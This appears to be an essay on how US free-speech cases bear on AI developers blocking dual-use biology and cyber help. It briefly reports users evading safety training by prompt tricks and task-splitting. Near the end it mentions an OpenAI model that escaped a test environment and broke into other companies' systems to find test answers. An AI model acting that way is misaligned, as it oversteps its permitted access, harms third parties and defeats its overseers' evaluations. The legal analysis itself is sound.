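Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, called a Cincinnati television reporter and invited him to a rally on a farm. The reporter's film showed twelve hooded figures, some carrying guns, around a burning cross. Only the participants and the news crew were there. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." He also said that 400,000 people would march on Congress on the Fourth of July. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law much like the one California had used against Whitney. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

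In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker directs the words to inciting or producing lawless action, that action is imminent, and the words are likely to bring it about.

The state has to prove all three. Earlier versions of the test were looser, even those written by the judges who did most to protect speech. In *Abrams*, Holmes would have allowed punishment for a present danger of immediate harm *or* an intent to bring it about, and Brandeis used a similar "or" in *Whitney*. *Brandenburg* protects both a speaker who wants a riot but has no chance of starting one and a speaker whose careless remark starts one.

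The justices struck down the Ohio law because neither its wording nor the trial judge's instructions separated mere advocacy from incitement to imminent lawless action. They did not apply the test to Brandenburg's speech, so the opinion gives little idea of how soon "imminent" is or how probable "likely" is. It also repeats a distinction from a 1961 case between teaching that violence is morally justified and "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action." Such preparation could presumably begin well before the violence, so the distinction does not fit easily with a strict requirement of imminence.

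The justices did not overrule *Dennis*. In a footnote, they treated it as consistent with the new rule, which is hard to accept because Vinson had refused in *Dennis* to make the government wait. Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, agreed with the result in *Brandenburg* but wrote that *Dennis* had distorted the clear and present danger test "beyond recognition." He wanted to abandon that test.

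The Court applied the new rule strictly four years later in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street in Bloomington, Indiana, when Gregory Hess, standing on the curb, shouted that they would take the street "later," or perhaps "again." He was convicted of disorderly conduct. Indiana's highest court upheld the conviction, relying on a finding that he had meant to incite the people near him to further lawlessness and was likely to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, noting that Hess had not addressed any particular person or group. It found no evidence that he intended his words to produce imminent disorder or that they were likely to do so.

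The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hess v. Indiana (1973)* takes the case to mean that the First Amendment protects advocacy of illegal action in the indefinite future. This rule is demanding, since Hess was shouting in front of a crowd that had just been blocking the street, with the police still there, and the Court still did not consider "later" imminent. The Court has never said how many hours or days would count as imminent.

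### Holder: a ban without imminence

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to punish some speech without showing that violence was imminent. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organization. Material support includes money, weapons, training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, nonviolent skills such as using international law and petitioning the United Nations.

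The Project lost six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, with Chief Justice John Roberts writing for the majority and Justice Stephen Breyer dissenting. Roberts accepted the government's view that even peaceful help can make attacks more likely, because it frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate. The government did not have to prove that the Project wanted an attack or that one was coming. This reasoning is much closer to bad tendency than to *Brandenburg*.

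The majority kept the exception fairly narrow. The speaker must know that the group has been designated or that it engages in terrorism, and must provide the help to the group or in coordination with it. Anyone may still praise the Kurdistan Workers' Party independently. The statute also limits training to teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge," as quoted in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*.

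The line between skills and general knowledge might help a developer decide what to block. It would separate a question about what a *k*-mer is from a request for help with a difficult step in growing a particular virus. But *Holder* depends on knowing who is receiving the help, and a developer usually doesn't know that. The case therefore offers more support for closing the accounts of an identified terrorist group than for blocking a subject for everyone. Trusted access also depends on identity, but uses it to allow help rather than refuse it, since the developer finds out who the users are before helping them.

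### The three elements applied to a model's answer

Suppose a state made it a crime for a developer's model to give certain answers about viruses, and the developer argued that the imminence test protected it. If the court treated the answers as somebody's protected speech, which lawyers dispute, the state would have trouble proving each element of the test. The state might reply that the test should not apply, because such answers give instructions and don't advocate anything.

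The state would first have to show that someone directed the answer to producing lawless action. A model has no intent that American law recognizes. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), adds that models usually misbehave despite their makers' intentions, and that it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether the AI itself intended harm. The developer does have intentions, but it built the model to answer questions on almost any subject, and it had not seen this request when the model replied. It knows that a few of its millions of users are probably dangerous, but it can know this without wanting them to succeed.

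A user who asks a model a question may well have a criminal purpose, but has not urged anyone to do anything. The state could look for both the purpose and the words in Brandenburg himself, but here the purpose belongs to the user and the words come from the model, so the state cannot find one speaker with both. The Brandenburg test still works when a person uses a model to write posts calling for a riot that evening and then publishes them, because that person has adopted the words.

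Imminence is even harder to show in biology. An attacker would need to obtain a pathogen, grow it, check that it worked and find a way to release it, which could take months. When a model answers a question about an early step, the harm is further away than anything Hess was talking about. The test would allow the state to intervene only near the end, when the attacker has already learned most of what a model could teach, so an imminence rule for models would leave the most useful help unrestricted.

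Computer attacks can happen much faster. Salib describes an early experiment in which an assistant based on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, broke into websites without human direction and exploited eleven of the fifteen weaknesses researchers tested. Current models are far more capable. When a model can run an attack itself, or write code that a user can run within minutes, the harm may well be imminent. But nobody has time to intervene unless the developer has already set up an automatic block.

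The third element is likelihood. *Brandenburg* is about the effect of particular words in a particular setting, and a single answer about a virus is very unlikely to cause an attack, even if hundreds of millions of answers together might. A court would have to add up the risks from many separate conversations to find the harm likely, and nothing in the opinion suggests that courts may do this.

A company does not have to follow *Brandenburg*, but it could apply a similar test to its users. The model would refuse only when a user had revealed a harmful purpose, the harm was imminent, and the answer would materially help the user cause it. Very few legitimate users would notice the policy. The colleague who asked about saponin and the researcher who asked about *k*-mers would both have got answers.

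Under an imminence policy, the people behind the chikungunya application would also have received help, whatever they were planning, because they had not expressed a harmful purpose. A speaker who wants to start a riot has to tell the crowd what to do, which usually makes the purpose clear, but a person who wants technical help can leave out the reason. The Iranian group did much the same with Claude when it split its malware project into innocent-looking pieces. An imminence policy would still catch careless and impulsive people, some of whom are dangerous, but it would do little against a patient attacker.

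### Rules that apply before harm is close

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that governments cannot wait for imminence if they want to prevent AI catastrophes. He is writing about laws, which the First Amendment limits, rather than companies' own policies. He reasons that a legislature cannot simply require safe code, because a model learns its own internal rules in training and nobody can read them reliably. In his view, regulators have to test what the model produces and attach legal consequences to the results, which in serious cases might include forbidding a release.

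Salib adds that these rules need a "buffer zone." Users soon found ways around the safety training of models such as GPT-4, often with just a clever prompt. If a model will explain how to make tear gas or rat poison, a determined user may be able to get it to explain VX, a far deadlier nerve agent. Salib would therefore let the law respond to the milder answer too. He thinks a ban limited to the very worst outputs might survive in court even if they were protected speech, but would not do enough to prevent a catastrophe. Adding a buffer zone would make the ban more effective but also more likely to be struck down. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a demanding test, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. If a court applied *Brandenburg* instead, Salib thinks the requirements of intent and imminence could be even harder for safety rules to meet.

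Salib's buffer zone, like the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers, would block some legitimate questions, such as a farmer's question about rat poison. Sanford justified punishing the manifesto by arguing that it was dangerous in itself, whereas Salib justifies the buffer by treating the answer about rat poison mainly as evidence that the model's safeguards are weak. A regulator can collect that evidence in a test before release. In principle, it could then require stronger safeguards against VX questions without making the model refuse the farmer, though developers may find it easier to block both.

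Salib's case for acting early is also stronger for catastrophic harms than for smaller ones. He accepts that lawsuits can efficiently deter small and moderate harms. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of liability cannot deter companies enough from risking one. This is a good reason to have rules in advance for biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to have them for outputs whose harm a court could remedy afterwards.

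Civil libertarians reply that if courts loosen the imminence requirement for AI, they will loosen it for people. A virus protocol is equally dangerous in a model's answer and in a scientist's paper. If a judge rules that the answer can be restricted because the harm would be great, even though it is remote, a prosecutor can cite that ruling against the scientist, and later perhaps against someone like Gitlow. The history of Holmes's test gives them reason to worry. Holmes first applied it to leaflets against a wartime draft, and three decades later Vinson used it to uphold prison sentences for teaching from communist books in peacetime. Douglas reviewed that history in *Brandenburg* and concluded that the threats had been "often loud but always puny," and that nervous judges had made them look serious. More recently, some lower federal courts have applied the imminence test loosely in cases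 about terrorist recruitment online.

Salib can answer that he leaves *Brandenburg* alone. He argues that a model's outputs are not anyone's protected speech, so a court could uphold an AI safety law without changing the rule for human speakers. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because people increasingly read and write with the help of models. Salib accepts that users have a constitutional interest in receiving what a model produces, though he thinks weaker protections should apply to it. A government that had banned every model from giving an answer would also be just as alarmed by the same text on a scientist's website.

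The reach of a looser standard would depend largely on the reason a court gave for it. If judges said that a sufficiently terrible harm need not be imminent, they would revive *Dennis*, and people who write manifestos would have as much to fear as AI companies. A ruling limited to technical help with weapons of mass destruction would threaten the writers much less. A developer that voluntarily blocks a virus protocol creates no precedent that a prosecutor could use against anyone.

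## United States v. Progressive and Rice v. Paladin: instructions rather than advocacy

A state could argue that the imminence test does not apply to a model's answer about viruses, because the answer is instruction rather than advocacy. American courts have dealt with instructions far less often than with advocacy. Two of the best-known cases on instructions are United States v. Progressive, about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and Rice v. Paladin, about a mail-order manual for contract killers.

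Volokh, a law professor, explains in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) why instructions may be more dangerous than advocacy. To commit a typical crime, a person needs the desire, the knowledge, and either some confidence of escaping or indifference to getting caught. Advocacy works mainly on the desire. Persuading someone who knows how to commit a crime safely but doesn't want to usually takes many speeches over a long time, during which that person also hears plenty of people say that one should obey the law. Someone who is already willing but doesn't know how only has to learn the method. Friends may still talk a would-be bomber out of using a bomb, but they can't make that person forget how to build one.

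Volokh therefore sees little reason to ask whether the harm is imminent. The imminence test targets speech that makes people act in the heat of the moment, whereas instructions mostly help people who plan. He thinks telling a criminal how to build a sophisticated bomb is at least as dangerous months before the attack as the day before. Earlier instructions may well be more dangerous, since they give the planner time to correct mistakes.

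### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical details. Morland said his information was already public. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

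In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine from publishing the technical passages. He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He relied on a narrow exception the Supreme Court described in 1931, when it suggested that a government could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The physicists who gave evidence disagreed with one another. Hans Bethe, who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the article described design ideas missing from the public literature. Warren accepted this and found that, although some of the facts were public, Morland had put them together more fully and accurately than anyone else in print.

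Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need heavy industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he feared what AI developers now call uplift, that the article would save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." He recalled that in the late 1930s, French physicists working on the chain reaction had left an elementary step out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. By the time of the case, about twenty-six years after the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one.

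He also compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would harm press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk." He also found no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but Warren, like Sanford in *Gitlow*, did not estimate how likely the harm he feared was. Warren also found that publication would do "direct, immediate and irreparable damage." The secret would be lost immediately, but the damage he described was that a foreign program might finish sooner than it otherwise would. That might still be years after publication, and any explosion would be a long way off.

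The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle. It warned Warren that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Such research might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that people badly needed to discuss. Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, but the mediation did not go ahead and he issued the injunction.

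The injunction lasted about six months. In September another Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a one-word order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, though Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that it still provides precedent for disputes over classified information.

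Once Hansen's letter was in print, an injunction against the magazine had little left to protect, so the government's decision to drop its case does not prove that the information was harmless. The episode suggests that the secret was easier to work out than Bethe believed, because two outsiders had come close to it. The absence of a visible disaster since then is poor evidence either way, because Warren predicted only that some country might develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, and a country that had saved two years would be unlikely to announce it.

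Volokh has a better reason for doubting the danger. Only advanced countries have the industry to build a hydrogen bomb, and those countries probably also have scientists who could work out the design. If so, the article would have given little help to anyone able to use it. The argument is weaker for a biological weapon if the attacker needs much less equipment and mainly lacks knowledge.

### The murder manual

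In January 1992 James Perry of Detroit ordered *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* and a book on making silencers from Paladin Press's catalog. A little over a year later he killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Trevor's father, Mildred's former husband, had hired Perry. Trevor had received a $2 million settlement for injuries that left him paralyzed, and his father stood to get the money if Trevor and Mildred died. Perry had followed the manual on many points, from how to find a client to how to get rid of the weapon.

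The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Both sides agreed that the publisher knew nothing about Perry's plans. A federal district judge held that the First Amendment protected the book and dismissed the suit, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996). The families appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland.

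In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (Luttig, 1997), a unanimous panel of three judges reversed that decision. Judge J. Michael Luttig, writing for the panel, thought the district judge had misread *Brandenburg*, in which the Supreme Court protected the "mere abstract teaching" that violence is right or necessary. In his view, the district judge had overlooked the word "abstract" and so had protected all teaching, including lessons in how to kill.

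Luttig pointed out that people commit many ordinary crimes with words, such as blackmail, perjury and conspiracy. One appeals court had rejected a free-speech defense from a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail to customers he had never met. Other appeals courts had upheld the convictions of speakers who taught audiences to file false tax returns. If prosecutors had to prove imminence in all such cases, the Supreme Court would have transformed criminal law in an opinion a few paragraphs long, and Luttig did not believe it had meant to. He concluded that the imminence test covers advocacy and does not protect a manual like *Hit Man*.

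Under Luttig's main reasoning, the families did not have to show that any murder was imminent when Perry received his copy of the book, more than a year before he used it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia makes the ruling sound narrower than it was by describing it as placing the book among speech that prepares people for imminent lawless action.

Paladin had made the decision much easier. To get a ruling on the constitutional question alone, the publisher stipulated, for that motion only, that it had assisted Perry and had intended criminals to use the book "upon receipt" to plan and carry out murder for hire. In return, the families conceded that Paladin had also marketed the book to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasize about crime.

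Volokh doubts that Paladin had the intent it admitted to in its stipulation. He thinks it wanted to make money and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only to stay out of legal trouble. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and very few of the buyers could have been contract killers. Luttig had already addressed this kind of doubt, writing that even without the stipulation, a jury could infer the intent from the book's stated purpose, its encouragement of killing, the way Paladin advertised it, and the lack of any believable lawful use.

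Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit* suggested that some of the stipulations had helped the judges rule against Paladin. Paladin's lawyer, Lee Levine, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the judges had let their dislike of the book decide the case.

Luttig tried to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that news reports could never lead to this kind of liability, and that films that inspire imitators almost never would. He also assumed that a publisher of instructions for activities that are lawful in some circumstances would not be liable merely because it foresaw, or even knew, that someone might misuse them. This assumption matters more to an AI developer than what he wrote about murder manuals, because most dual-use science has lawful uses.

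The Fourth Circuit decided only that the First Amendment did not block the suit, which left the families to prove their case at trial. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. In 1999, six years after the murders, the publisher settled, paid the families millions of dollars and stopped selling the book. According to Volokh, the text then became easier to get, because people who were not worried about lawsuits posted it online for free.

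### What else helps criminals

Volokh's term "crime-facilitating speech" covers any communication that, intentionally or not, makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit a crime or similar wrong, or to get away with one. As some of his examples show, the category includes far more than weapons manuals.

| Information | Who might misuse it | Who else has a use for it |
|---|---|---|
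| A security flaw in a popular operating system | Hackers | Programmers who have to fix it |
| How detectives investigate a poisoning | A would-be poisoner | Detectives in training |
| The name of a witness to a crime | The criminal | Citizens judging whether the witness is credible |
| A secret government demand for library records | The suspect, who may flee | Voters who suspect an abuse of power |
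| How to take an illegal drug more safely | Someone tempted to try it | People who would have taken it anyway |

A publisher usually cannot tell these readers apart, so a ban prevents the good uses along with the bad. Volokh also sees more value in technical details than Warren did. Suppose a government wants a system for tracing bullets to guns, and a critic believes criminals can easily defeat it. The critic will persuade few people if the law forbids explaining how. Volokh would protect most such speech even if it slightly raised the murder rate.

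Volokh would make three exceptions, all limited to information that substantially helps a criminal. A government could punish someone who gives such information to a few people while knowing that they will probably use it for a crime. A retired burglar who tells a friend how to open a particular safe would be guilty, even if he sincerely urged the friend not to do it. A government could also ban the publication of facts with almost no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords. It could also restrict information that might cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information also has good uses. Volokh is quite confident about cases like the burglar's but tentative about the rest.

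The extraordinary harms he has in mind are single incidents that kill tens of thousands of people. He does not ask a judge to multiply those deaths by their probability, as the *Dennis* formula requires, because he thinks the probability is too hard to estimate to be useful. He relies instead on the size of the harm to keep the exception from spreading to lesser dangers. This avoids invented probabilities, but it would also allow a ban on information that is very unlikely ever to reach a capable attacker.

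Volokh's example from biology is a 2001 paper on a form of mousepox that vaccines could not stop. The same technology might work on smallpox, so the paper alerted governments to a threat they needed to prepare for, but it also made that threat worse. Volokh admits that restricting such research could hurt the people developing defenses more than it hurts attackers.

### The statute on teaching weapons

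Federal law already punishes some instruction in weapons. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code covers teaching another person to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. One provision applies only if the teacher or distributor intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The other applies only if they give it to a person "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime. Volokh notes in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* that this second provision basically concerns information given to individuals, which makes it close to his rule about the burglar.

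The requirement protects a chemistry teacher who has no reason to suspect a student, but it also produces odd results. In 2002 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website with bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty under the intent provision. David Touretzky, who despised Austin's politics, then posted the same guide so that people could judge the prosecution. A bomber could learn as much from either copy, but only Austin had admitted to the forbidden intent. Volokh considers intent an unhelpful test for published material, largely because the text is equally dangerous whatever the publisher intended. Courts also have to guess at the publisher's intent.

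### A manual that answers questions

Warren could read Morland's article, and officials could mark the passages they wanted removed. But a model's answer can't be reviewed this way in advance, because the model generates it only after someone asks, and a differently worded question gets a different answer. To act beforehand, a government would have to restrain a whole kind of answer or the release of the model, which would block much more than a few technical passages.

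However, Warren's account of the danger fits a model rather well. A model can gather scattered public facts into one explanation, as Morland did. It can also help with blind alleys that no author foresaw, because a user whose design fails can describe the failure and ask what went wrong, which a magazine reader cannot do.

Luttig wrote that *Hit Man* was so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the murderer. A model that answers follow-up questions comes closer to that description than any book. But the families could sue Paladin only after three people had died, and their case depended on intent. A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests has tried to prevent the misuse that Paladin admitted it intended. Advice on growing viruses also has many lawful uses, so Luttig's assumption that merely knowing of possible misuse isn't enough for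 liability would probably protect the developer. His ruling therefore removes imminence as an obstacle but gives a state little else to use against a careful company.

Section 842(p) can apply before anyone is killed, even if no attack is imminent. If a man tells a chemist that he plans to bomb an office, the chemist breaks the law as soon as he explains how to do it. When an AI model answers the same request, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone at the company who knew about the plan.

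The statute still suggests a workable rule for the model itself, which is to refuse weapons help to any user who has revealed a violent purpose, however distant the attack. A model can follow this rule more easily than a publisher can, because a long conversation may reveal a user's purpose, while Paladin learned nothing about Perry except what he ordered. A user who starts by asking how to grow a virus may go on to ask how to release it in a crowded building, although a patient attacker would not ask the second question.

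The exception for extraordinary harms works best against the patient attacker because it does not depend on what the user reveals or how soon the harm would come. It would support blocking help with vaccine-resistant smallpox before anyone had tried to make it. The chikungunya application is a harder case because chikungunya disables many more people than it kills, and even an altered strain might not cause deaths on the scale Volokh has in mind.

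Volokh was writing about what governments may punish and expressly left aside what speakers should choose to withhold, but some of his observations bear on that choice. He notes that criminals want reliable instructions suited to their particular task, because they don't want to be killed by their own bombs. He expects organized terrorists to find good instructions regardless of the law, but thinks a lack of trustworthy ones may deter amateurs. A model that diagnoses a user's mistakes offers more reliability than a file found online.

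A developer might therefore let its model explain general principles but refuse to troubleshoot the most dangerous procedures. The refusal would restrict public debate less than Warren's injunction did, since scientists could still publish and argue about the same facts. It would mostly harm vaccine researchers who need help with failed experiments.

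## Garcia v. Character Technologies: liability after harm, and whether outputs are speech

A developer could also let its model answer almost anything and leave the courts to decide who pays if someone gets hurt. The developer wouldn't refuse one user an answer because of a guess about what others might do with it, and judges could examine an actual injury instead of predicting one. American courts have started to decide liability for harm involving chatbots, mostly in cases about suicide and violence. One of the earliest rulings came in a suit over the death of a teenager in Florida.

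### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with AI characters, and he talked mostly with ones from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised a Daenerys Targaryen character that he would come home to her. He asked what would happen if he came home right now. The reply was "please do my sweet king," and he took his own life moments later.

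By then the harm was minutes away, but neither message mentioned death. A safeguard that checked only for imminent danger would have had to connect those messages with earlier conversations that mentioned suicide.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, its two founders, and Google. She claimed, among other things, that they had negligently released a defective product, failed to warn users about it, and deceived them with characters that insisted they were real people. According to her complaint, the founders had earlier worked at Google on a chatbot called LaMDA, but Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and launched Character.AI about a year later. If her account is right, Google's refusal only delayed the public release of this kind of chatbot until the founders could build one elsewhere.

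### What the judge decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide only whether the suit could go ahead, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, because she thought its position was similar to that of a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had once let challenge a law on behalf of the young men she could not sell to.

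The company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and Conway was not prepared to hold that it was "at this stage." The company's lawyers had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and other devices, and that the lawyers had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM," a large language model, do the same. She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and she left the lawyers free to make a better argument later.

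The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product, but only for faults in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, and not for the ideas in the conversations. This distinction would be hard to apply to a biology answer, which does harm through the information in it. A victim's family could argue that the lack of a safety classifier was a design fault, but it is a fault only because it lets the information through.

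On negligence, Conway applied a Florida rule that anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others," and can control that risk, has a duty to take precautions. She held that Garcia had alleged enough to show this duty. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Google's employees had researched the dangers of its chatbots, and Conway thought this supported an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

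That reasoning gives developers an incentive not to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a company tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, a plaintiff can later use the results to show that the company knew of the danger. Courts could correct this by treating a failure to test as negligent in itself.

The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which calls Conway's analysis cursory, explains that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement therefore left Conway's preliminary view as the best-known American ruling on whether chatbots produce speech, and it meant that no jury decided whether the app had caused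 Sewell's death.

### The suits against OpenAI

By August 2026 a tracker cited by Tone listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, many concerning ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, accuse it of coaching their son to kill himself. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines' case is one of thirteen that a San Francisco judge has coordinated, as reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

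Another suit is closer to the problem of dual-use information. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI a year later. She says the student charged with the murders had asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. Someone who wanted to avoid crowds might ask the same question. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the plan, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

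Joshi wanted OpenAI to build ChatGPT so that it would alert someone to "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public," as quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She does not argue that it should have refused every question about crowds. Her suit concerns a past shooting, but a court that accepted her argument would be telling developers when to step in before a future one, under a rule that would resemble an imminence test.

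Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages suicide and helps people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. British Columbia has also sued the company over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

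The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which bar a company from selling a dangerous product while lying about its safety. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. It lets the states challenge what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, which raises fewer constitutional problems than challenging what ChatGPT told its users. The approach would be less useful after a biological attack, because a company that had openly described its model as dangerous would have a defense to the charge of lying, and the victims would probably never have read its marketing.

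### Whether anyone is speaking

OpenAI will probably make the argument Conway declined to accept, so other judges will have to consider whether a model's output is protected speech. Salib thinks it is not, because nobody with free-speech rights is communicating through it. The model has no rights. Its developer built it to produce nearly any output and does not know what it will produce next, and the user asks a question but does not write the answer.

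In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, takes the opposite view. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The justices based the decision on the addressee's right to receive it. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read what a hostile foreign government sends them, they may read what a machine writes, whether or not anyone is speaking.

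Barthold also argues that developers have their own right to editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. A majority reasoned that a company expresses something of its own when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. Barthold thinks a developer does the same when it selects training data and sets limits on what its model will say. He concedes that this part of *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the result, which was to send the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the laws' full reach.

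Conway had relied on a separate opinion in the same case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished two kinds of automation. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. Barrett was less sure that anyone makes such a choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool work out what is hateful. Barthold answers that parade organizers have First Amendment protection even if they let everyone march, and that nobody doubts Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected, although Pollock didn't know exactly where the paint would land.

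Pollock saw the painting before he sold it, but nobody at the developer reads a model's answer before the user does. Barrett's distinction suggests that a developer has a stronger claim to be expressing itself when it restricts a model than when the model answers. A company that writes rules against explaining nerve agents, and trains a classifier to enforce them, has chosen to exclude particular content, but it has made no comparable choice about an answer that none of its employees foresaw.

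Other scholars defend protection without going as far as Barthold. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that developers may have speech rights in their models' output, but they put more weight on the rights of users, who read the output and use it in their own writing. Cass Sunstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that an AI system has no free-speech rights itself, but that restricting it can violate the rights of people who speak through it or want to read its output. He thinks it matters a great deal whether a law targets a viewpoint or a subject. A ban on instructions for growing a virus would target a subject.

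The table extends these views to two imagined laws. One would require developers to block instructions for making dangerous pathogens, and the other would forbid them from blocking any lawful question about biology.

| | Law requiring the block | Law forbidding the block |
|---|---|---|
| Salib | Allowed, with some attention to users' interests | Probably allowed, since the developer would not be forced to speak |
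| Barthold | Allowed only if no less restrictive law would serve a compelling interest | Violates the developer's editorial control |
| Volokh, Lemley and Henderson | Allowed if the government could ban the same text from a human author | The developer could object, but its rights are less certain than its users' |
| Sunstein | Much the same, and easier to defend if the law favors no viewpoint | Depends on whether the developer's rules count as human expression |

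The disagreement over the first law is smaller than it looks. Preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, so a ban limited to the worst pathogens might survive even Barthold's test. Volokh's exception for extraordinary harms would probably cover it too. Salib's buffer zone would be much harder to defend under Barthold's test.

They disagree more sharply about the second law. If outputs are nobody's speech, a government that can ban outputs about viruses can perhaps also require them. Barthold warns that such a government could also dictate what models say about politics or history. People who want mandatory safety rules may welcome Salib's conclusion, but it would weaken a cautious developer's best constitutional argument for refusing to answer.

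When a model acts instead of talking, as in a cyberattack it carries out itself, courts may be able to assign liability without settling whether its outputs are speech. Tone gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to the test. A company hurt by such a break-in can complain about the damage without objecting to anything the model said.

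### The mushroom guide

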